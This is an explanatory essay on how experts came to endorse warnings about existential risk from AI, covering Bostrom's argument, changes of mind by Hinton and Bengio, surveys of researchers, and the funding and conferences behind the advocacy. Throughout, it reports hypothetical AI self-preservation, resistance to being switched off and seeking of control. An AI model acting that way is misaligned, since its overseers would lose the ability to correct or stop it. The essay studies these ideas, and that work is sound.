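# Expert endorsement and intellectual authority in advocacy on AI risk

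## What counts as an expert endorsement of AI risk, and who has given one?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. Scientists have warned of something like it since at least 1960. Since 2014, a growing number of well-known people have endorsed the warning, including Nobel laureates, founders of modern AI research, heads of AI companies, evangelical leaders and actors. Campaigners cite these endorsements to governments and the public, and critics dispute how much weight they deserve.

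An endorsement is a public act in which a person supports a claim or demand under their own name, such as signing an open letter, giving a speech or resigning in protest. Private worries and anonymous survey answers do not count. Whether an endorsement is an expert one depends on what the person knows about and which claim they are endorsing.

### The argument that people endorse

Most versions of the argument have four steps:

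1. AI may come to outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual name for such AI is superintelligence.
2. Its goals may not be ours.
3. We may be unable to correct it or switch it off.
4. The loss could be permanent.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015) went through the argument's steps and the early objections to them in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

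The case for superhuman machines starts from physics. No physical law stops anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain does, as four scientists pointed out in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article of May 2014. They added an idea from the mathematician Irving Good, who had realised in 1965 that a machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design again and again. Bostrom put the speed of such a process as a ratio:

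rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how hard improvement is. At some "crossover point" the system itself supplies most of the effort, and growth could then become very fast.

Brundage reports three doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a collection of many good mental modules, with no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology, a rough measure of effort, is closely related to how fast the technology then improves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's AI methods at the Université de Montréal, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might block progress in AI. He no longer talks that way, and Hardin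 (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as expecting that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". Hanson's and Grace's objections are about speed. If they are right, people would have more time to notice and fix a mistake, which weakens the third step more than the first.

Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"). An agent as clever as Einstein could want nothing except to count blades of grass. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had earlier considered the same problem from the perspective of the person giving the orders. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle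 factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

Wiener and Bostrom gave different reasons why people might not be able to simply switch off a dangerous machine. Wiener's was speed, since by the time a driver's senses report the danger, the car may already have hit the wall. Bostrom argued that a very wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources ("instrumental convergence"). Being switched off would interfere with nearly all of these goals. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the whole existential risk argument to Wiener and takes him to mean that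 capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. A passage in Wiener's essay comparing machines to clever slaves who dominated their masters gives that reading some support, but most of the essay concerns machines that act too fast and follow instructions too literally, which can do great damage without rebelling.

If the other steps hold in a strong enough form, the outcome would be permanent. Extinction is irreversible, and disempowerment could last because the people who wanted to reverse it would face something better than they are at planning, persuasion and building weapons. Bostrom thought a single AI project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals globally, whatever they were.

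People who accept the argument can still disagree enormously about how likely the outcome is. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. If the four steps are the only route to catastrophe, P(doom) is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have come true. Someone who gives the first step 80% and each of the others 50% ends up at 10%.

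Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished the view that the risk could still be ignored. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are much less impressed. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers from a September 2024 search and found a fragmented literature full of bold claims, many of them unsupported. Quite a few of the papers tie loss of control to machine consciousness or self-awareness, which the four steps above do not require. Bareis and colleagues also hold that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. Readers then look at who believes the argument, and Bareis and colleagues note that acclaimed scientists have given it considerable legitimacy and media attention.

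### Expertise and intellectual authority

Expertise is knowledge and skill in a domain that make a person's judgements about it more reliable than a layperson's. Intellectual authority is the standing that leads others to take a person's views seriously, whether or not that standing is based on relevant expertise.

Stephen Hawking and Jacob Steinhardt both signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. Hawking was among the most famous scientists alive, but his field was theoretical physics. He gave the warning reported in BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* in answer to a question about the software he used to communicate. Steinhardt, then a PhD student in AI at Stanford, had the training in the subject that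 Hawking lacked, but hardly anyone outside the field would have known his name.

Intellectual authority in the loose sense requires only that other people defer. Philosophers have a stricter notion, "epistemic authority". Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Person A is an epistemic authority for person B in some domain if B correctly believes that A is able and willing to help B reach knowledge in that domain, and if A has that ability because A is in a much better position to know. This kind of authority is relative to the person who defers, whereas expertise, for Lange, means passing an absolute threshold. A good second-year student can therefore be an authority for a beginner without being an expert, and an expert whom nobody recognises is not an authority for anyone.

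Who counts as an "expert" is open to argument. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Featured signatories are grouped on its signature page as "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both chief executives of AI companies, are in the first group. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is in the second. So is Mira Murati, whom the page lists as OpenAI's chief technology officer, while Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, is listed as an AI scientist. Sociologists call this boundary-work, meaning efforts to define who counts as an expert or what counts as science. A person's label can also change. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2014 article in The Independent, appeared there as a physics professor. Hardin describes Tegmark, now president of the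 Future of Life Institute, as a professor doing AI research.

The case for listening to superforecasters is different. Researchers select them for their record of accurate short-range forecasts, which can be on any subject, so a superforecaster may know little about how AI works.

### Coalitions and communities

Endorsers seldom act alone, and political scientists have two terms for the groups they form. One is "advocacy coalition", which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith used for people and organisations that share core beliefs about a policy problem and coordinate over years to change policy. A civil servant, a journalist, a donor and a professor can all belong to the same coalition.

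Peter Haas's term "epistemic community" is narrower. It means a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. The members agree on what causes the problem and how to judge arguments about it, and officials turn to them for information they need.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in 2025, shows how much an epistemic community and an advocacy coalition can differ. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for current AI. Other signatories included the political broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The signatories as a whole are plainly not an epistemic community, although some of them may form one. They are an advocacy coalition only to the extent that they go on working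 together, and signing the same statement is poor evidence of that.

Coalitions often convey expert support through a consensus message, which tells an audience what share of experts agree on a claim. Hardin reports that Tegmark came close to this at the launch when he claimed that 95% of Americans oppose racing towards superintelligence and that experts "want to ban it". He gave no percentage for the experts.

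### Four things a person may endorse

Someone who speaks out about AI risk may be endorsing any of the following:

- that the risk is real;
- that it deserves priority;
- that a given policy is right;
- that a given organisation can be trusted.

Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark that addresses only whether the risk is real. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement also addressed how much priority it deserves, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't call for a law, a regulator or a pause, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it while their companies kept building more capable systems.

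The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) endorsed a policy. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The Statement on Superintelligence is also a policy demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support.

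Trust in an organisation is the easiest of the four to overlook. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, he also said that "Google has acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported both his warning and this praise. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, withdrew that kind of trust. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he accused AI firms of recklessly rushing to build self-improving superintelligent models.

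A person can hold any one of these views and reject the others. Someone may think the risk is real but a six-month pause useless, or may want superintelligence banned for reasons that have little to do with extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, explaining why he signed the call for a ban, complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. The 2015 open letter is the easiest to mistake for a stronger endorsement than it was. Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", and the word "extinction" does not appear in it. Yann LeCun, now one of the best-known sceptics about existential risk, signed it as head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

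Support for "AI safety" is even vaguer. Wang compares a 2022 White House blueprint, in which safety includes preventing discrimination and bias, with a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, aimed at preventing mass casualties and very large financial damage. A person could support either document in the name of safety without supporting the other.

### Chronology

Some dates in this history need care because the Future of Life Institute's web pages do not always give the release date. Its page for the 2015 letter is dated October of that year, but *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, announced the same letter on 11 January.

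- 6 May 1960: Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines may act too fast for people to understand or stop them in time.
- 1 May 2014: Hawking and Tegmark, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek, wrote in The Independent that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learn to avoid the risks.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it.
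- 2 December 2014: Hawking gave his warning to the BBC.
- 11 January 2015: More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers put their names to the open letter on research priorities. The count later passed 11,000.
- 22 March 2023: This is the date on the pause letter. A week later Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among them, and the total has since reached 31,810.
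- 1 May 2023: Hinton announced his departure from Google.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, with Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures.
- March 2026: Conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a demand that AI serve people instead of replacing them.
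- 8 September 2026: Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, as TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported. Key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI firms may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

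## Why do eminent scientists change their minds about AI risk?

In 2018 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had much the same standing and evidence. They had worked together for years on neural networks and shared that year's Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. None of them was worried about superintelligence. By mid-2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun was still unworried.

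Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all gave interviews for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), and their reasons for being calm about AI largely explain which of them later changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio mainly thought such machines were far off, while LeCun mainly thought people would be able to control them. Rapid progress in AI could undermine Hinton's and Bengio's reason but not LeCun's.

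### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton told Robinson in about 2016 (*U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton*) that it would probably be quite a long time before anyone needed to worry about the rise of the machines, and that swarms of small armed drones were far more urgent. He also thought computers might take a very long time to understand "poetry or jokes or satire" as well as people do. In 2018 he told Ford that nuclear war and a lethal virus made by a disgruntled graduate student were both much bigger threats than AI. He guessed that a machine that could pass for a person through two hours of conversation was 10 to 100 years away, with a very small chance of arriving before the end of the next decade.

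Then a Google language model called PaLM explained to him why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he told The Spectator Australia in 2023. Explaining a joke was very close to the ability he had singled out in 2016 as far off.

Hinton's other reason came from comparing brains with digital computers. A brain stores what it knows in the strengths of the connections between its neurons. No two brains are wired the same way, so one person can't use another's connection strengths, and a teacher has to talk while the pupil works out the rest. A digital neural network stores its connection strengths as numbers, so engineers can run thousands of identical copies, train each on different text, and apply the combined changes to every copy. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he told an MIT Technology Review conference in May 2023, as quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer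 Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

Digital models can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second, so passing on a billion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13 years of non-stop talking. Hinton (2023) writes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital hardware uses a lot of energy and requires very precise manufacturing. In return, the same model can run on any suitable machine, "which makes the model immortal".

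Hinton had known most of this for years. He had told Ford in 2018 that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and that very advanced AI would have to be a community of systems pooling what they learned. He had also told Robinson that the learning rule in artificial networks might be better than the brain's. In 2023, for the first time, a model was good enough to make the comparison alarming. Language models had far fewer connections than a brain but, by his estimate, knew a thousand times as much as any person. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said it made him nervous to think that digital intelligence "might just be better" than the analog kind in human brains.

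This argument is about how capable machines may become, not whether they will have bad goals or resist correction. Hinton relies on a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence for those claims, arguing that an AI that can set its own sub-goals will soon find that getting more control helps with nearly everything else.

Accounts of why Hinton resigned from Google differ. Fortune (2023) reported that he left specifically to share his concerns, having "suddenly switched" his views. Brown gives Hinton's age, 75, as part of the reason. A year later, Hinton told an interviewer from the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. He concentrated on the existential threat because many people were calling it science fiction. His departure was therefore probably less of a sacrifice than some headlines suggested, although this doesn't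 affect whether his warning is right.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio was blunter than Hinton in 2018. He told Ford that he wasn't concerned about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, that such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", and that they might be distracting people from killer robots and political advertising. He allowed that things could be different in a few decades.

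In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio gave his own account of what happened next. It begins with him reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which did not change his mind. He understood the argument that AI might not do what people intend, but carried on with his research. Human-level AI still seemed decades to centuries away, and he felt good about his work.

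When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio started by looking for its mistakes, and he found some. Within a month or two, though, he was more impressed than reassured, because the program had largely mastered language and could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which Bengio had spent years trying to add to neural networks, and the improvement probably came from more computing power and data, with no basic change in design. He was also working on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

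He signed the pause letter that spring. He also began reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Much of the essay is about why this was hard to accept. Bengio had built his career and identity around doing something useful for humanity, and a person in that position is tempted to dismiss the thought or reach for a comforting argument. He writes that he had been "somehow looking the other way", and that thinking about his 20-month-old grandchild made this harder to keep doing. Time quotes him comparing the experience to thinking you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb. He never said he felt "lost" over his life's work, and he rejects a BBC headline saying that he did. In another essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not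 worry".

Wanting to be wrong is some evidence against ordinary wishful thinking. It doesn't rule out other biases, and Bengio says he probably still has some.

### Stuart Russell

Russell's concern is older and came from the theory of rational agents. When Ford asked him to define AI, he gave the standard definition, similar to the one in his widely used textbook, that an entity is intelligent to the extent that "its actions are expected to achieve its objectives".

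Somebody has to supply the machine's objectives in that definition, and may supply the wrong ones. If they are wrong, a more intelligent machine is by definition better at bringing about something nobody wanted. This is the problem Wiener illustrated with his bottle factory, restated in textbook terms. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

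This argument does not depend on what any existing program can do, so Russell could worry about AI risk before ChatGPT existed. He co-wrote the article in The Independent in May 2014. He also expected rapid progress at some point. He told Ford that once a machine could read at more than kindergarten level, it would "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done".

### Where Yann LeCun parts from them

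LeCun gave Ford several reasons for not worrying:

- The wish to take over the world "is not correlated with intelligence, it's correlated with testosterone".
- People learn most of their values, and engineers can train machines to behave well, as parents do with children.
- Making AI safe will be much easier than making it intelligent, just as the car engine was harder to invent than brakes and seat belts.
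- Progress always runs into friction and limits on resources, so machines won't leap from rat-level to superhuman intelligence within weeks.
- If a general AI did go wrong, a more specialised AI designed to destroy it would probably win.

The remark about testosterone doesn't address the argument it was meant to answer. Ford pointed out that Bostrom's scenario doesn't require an AI that wants power, only one that pursues its goal in a harmful way. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. That is a fair reply to an oversimplified version of the scenario, but it doesn't address the case where people choose a goal that looks sensible and get it slightly wrong.

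LeCun's argument about training is better, and Hinton accepts part of it. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton also compares making AI behave to bringing up a child, mostly by setting a good example. LeCun concludes that training will work, whereas Hinton concludes only that it is the main method available and doubts that it will still work once the child is much cleverer than the parents. The only good example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which he says took a lot of evolution to produce.

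Hinton described the disagreement the same way in the Edinburgh interview. He said LeCun thinks people will be able to make these systems do what people want because people build them. Hinton expects that useful agents will need some sense of self-preservation and the ability to create sub-goals, and that they will soon want more control.

Of the four steps, LeCun more or less accepts the first, given enough time, but rejects the second and third. He never claimed that machines would stay stupid, so better language models don't refute him. Neither man has much evidence on the point they disagree on. Children don't grow up to be more capable than the whole of society, and Hinton's generalisation about who controls whom comes from animals and people, which nobody designed.

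### Four explanations

Surprise at what AI could do explains quite well why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. It doesn't explain Russell, who was worried years earlier, or LeCun, who saw the same systems and didn't become worried. Some surprises also left Bengio unworried. He told Ford in 2018 that he had been amazed by a program that wrote captions for pictures, and that the breakthroughs in translation and the board game Go had been unexpected too, but he still wasn't worried. Surprise seems to have mattered when AI gained the particular ability whose absence had reassured each man, which was handling jokes for Hinton and reasoning for Bengio.

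Exposure to the arguments explains these changes of mind less well. Bengio read a book of them without changing course, and LeCun dismissed Bostrom's argument as soon as he heard it from Ford. Hinton already had the main premise of his later argument before he changed his mind. Exposure may still have been necessary, since Bengio could draw on Russell's reasoning once he stopped believing his earlier timetable. Of the four, only Russell seems to have been persuaded by argument alone.

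The influence of peers is harder to judge, because people often don't notice it in themselves. Bengio credits a lecture by Hinton at Cambridge with explaining why human-level AI would automatically become superhuman. But CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) dates it to 25 May, two months after the pause letter, which Bengio had signed. The lecture may have strengthened his view but didn't start it. Hinton says he is "very good at ignoring what other people say", and he spent decades on neural networks while most of his field thought they were a waste of time. In 2018 he knew that Hassabis, a colleague at the same company, believed that general AI was achievable, and put their disagreement down to "different predictions about the future". The best evidence against a strong peer effect is that LeCun, who was once Hinton's postdoc and whom Bengio called a friend, did not change his mind.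 These cases all involve individual contact, and conferences and research grants may work differently.

The remaining explanation is that scientists are freer to worry about AI risk when doing so wouldn't harm their careers, but career concerns probably affect when people speak more than what they believe. Hinton, who was about to retire, and LeCun, who was a vice president at Facebook, fit this explanation. Bengio doesn't, because he had no corporate employer in 2018 and was free to worry, yet he called the scenarios science fiction. Hinton also changed his mind while still at Google and left afterwards.

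Even that effect may be weakening. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two months later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said, while still working there, that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Retirement also doesn't remove the difficulty Bengio describes, of having to think badly of one's own life's work.

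### Do the arguments persuade other researchers?

Four famous men are a small sample, and each has told his story many times. Vael Gates took a more systematic approach in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, by interviewing around 100 AI experts. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. The experts preferred material written by people in their own field, with more technical content and less philosophy. This suggests that who makes the argument matters, but it doesn't show how many of the experts changed their minds.

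For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used the interviews to design a survey. He transcribed 42 of them, had the language model Claude extract the main objections, and turned these into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics.

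The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with six of the statements, followed by each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
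| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

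Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think it would have no goals of its own, they could switch it off, and the risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect it to have drives towards self-preservation and to think researchers should be concerned. Many of these correlations between beliefs are modest, and plenty of respondents must hold a mixture of the two views.

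The 77% figure (78% in Field's abstract) is the most likely to be quoted, but it reflects a weak form of agreement. Since 43% also thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. On other questions, 57% thought some AIs might have welfare that people should care about, 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time.

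Safety researchers and other respondents in the survey gave fairly similar answers about self-preservation drives, but they differed much more on whether people can always turn the machines off. Hinton and LeCun disagree on roughly the same point. The survey included about ten safety researchers at most.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument about shared sub-goals such as self-preservation. Field's abstract mistakenly states that only 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Yet 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so a good many people accept something like the idea without knowing the term.

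Respondents who knew terms from AI safety research were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The survey can't establish that reading about AI safety makes people worried. Concern may instead lead people to read, as it did for Bengio, who studied AI safety in earnest after he had become worried. People who find the first article unconvincing are also unlikely to learn the field's terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the survey, and they would be both well read and worried even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. The correlation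 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to blame their concern on ignorance.

The survey also tested whether reading about AI risk raises concern. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: Russell on the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents liked Russell's best. Concern rose a little overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the WIRED article did. Some respondents were scathing, and one complained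 of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the test could have missed anything except a large effect. It also measured the effect of only a few minutes of reading, which is a poor guide to the effect of months of it.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer encounter with the arguments had a clearer effect on a different kind of audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. The event lasted about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares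 the answers that 89 people gave before and after it.

The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

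Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimates and one lowered them. Of the ten who described their previous exposure as "expert level", none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend. "Expert" here means only that a person claimed to know the arguments well. The whole sample included only eight faculty members or academic researchers, in any subject.

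The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 who came are missing from the comparison. There was no control group or follow-up, and the speaker was one of the two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour listening to the speaker.

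The answers from before the talk count somewhat against the view that people become more concerned about AI risk as they learn more about it. On average, those who had read a great deal about AI risk gave estimates no higher than those who had read very little. By the end of the evening, the newcomers' estimates tended to be higher than the experts'.

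## What part did organisations, meetings and money play?

In 2011 the people most worried about superintelligence worked mainly outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in about 2000, and many people who shared its concerns met on LessWrong, a web forum. Most academics thought the subject "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In 2023 two Turing Award winners and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Advances in AI explain part of that change, but people also had to bring the argument to respected scientists and pay for that work.

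### From emails to a closed conference

In 2011 a LessWrong member called Alexander Kruel began emailing AI researchers. In his letter, which the LessWrong wiki's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* reproduces, he asked for the recipient's opinion "as a noted expert" and explained that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog". He reasoned that even researchers who disagreed would at least have heard of the risk, and might mention it to students and colleagues.

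AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 participating experts. Kruel asked them how likely human extinction would be as a result of "badly done" AI, meaning a self-modifying general AI that nobody had proved safe. Most found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer, an exception, thought people were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them around.

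Twenty of these researchers gave full timetables, and their median estimate was an even chance by 2035 of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Like LeCun later, many of the researchers must have been calm for some reason other than thinking such machines were far off.

Some LessWrong readers worried that the emails would do harm. A commenter on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* thought that loaded questions might "make the marginal researcher less receptive to serious arguments". It is not known whether they had this effect, but a stranger writing on behalf of a blog had little intellectual authority.

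Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and ran an institute there, the Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*, which was partly a work of advocacy. In a notice of early 2015, the institute listed the book, a fellowship and two research programmes as ways it and its funders had been "pushing for" this kind of research.

The next step was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, supported by Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. A LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, noted that they did not make the event public until it was over. Company researchers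 could therefore talk about human extinction without the press reporting it the next day.

To an AI researcher, this was an event run by colleagues, since most of the 11 members of the scientific organising committee were AI researchers with senior posts. They included Russell and Peter Norvig, who had written the standard textbook together, Francesca Rossi, who was president of the main international AI conference organisation, and all three founders of DeepMind. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, also members, had already led a panel on the long-term future of AI for AAAI, the field's main professional society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended but were not on the committee.

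The first day of the programme covered ordinary subjects, with an overview followed by a session on jobs and the economy. On the second evening, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky was on the panel. The schedule also left time after lunch on both days for "free play" and small discussions on the beach.

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, wrote the first draft of the open letter and its list of research priorities. They kept to wording that AI researchers with very different views could sign, and more than 5,000 people soon signed the letter. Musk, who had been at the conference, gave $10 million for research grants.

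That was a lot of money for the subject at the time. When the charity evaluator GiveWell looked at who else was working on it, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, it found Musk's donation and "a few relatively small nonprofit/academic institutes". Howie Lempel of GiveWell had also been in San Juan. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe his job as investigating global catastrophic risk for the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became the best-known donor in AI safety.

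It is hard to tell how many minds the conference changed. Russell had published his warning eight months earlier, DeepMind's founders had been interested in the subject for years, and nobody surveyed the participants before and after. The organisers gave people who were already concerned a chance to meet one another, and gave sceptics a statement they could sign without embarrassment. The institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017.

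### Careers, prizes and policy posts

Paul Christiano was a PhD student when he went to San Juan. He later worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of his non-profit.

People who want a career like this now have a standard route. Many start with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, or with its offshoot, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The MATS programme pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

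Donors have also paid for prizes and policy jobs. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* of 2023 awarded $225,000 to six essays offering new considerations that might change the funder's views on AI risk and when advanced AI will arrive. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society estimates that non-profits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Metcalf is a critic, and he gave no breakdown of the figure in the interview where it appears, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Fellows in congressional offices can explain the argument about AI risk to legislators who are unlikely to read Bostrom's work.

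### One community, four mechanisms

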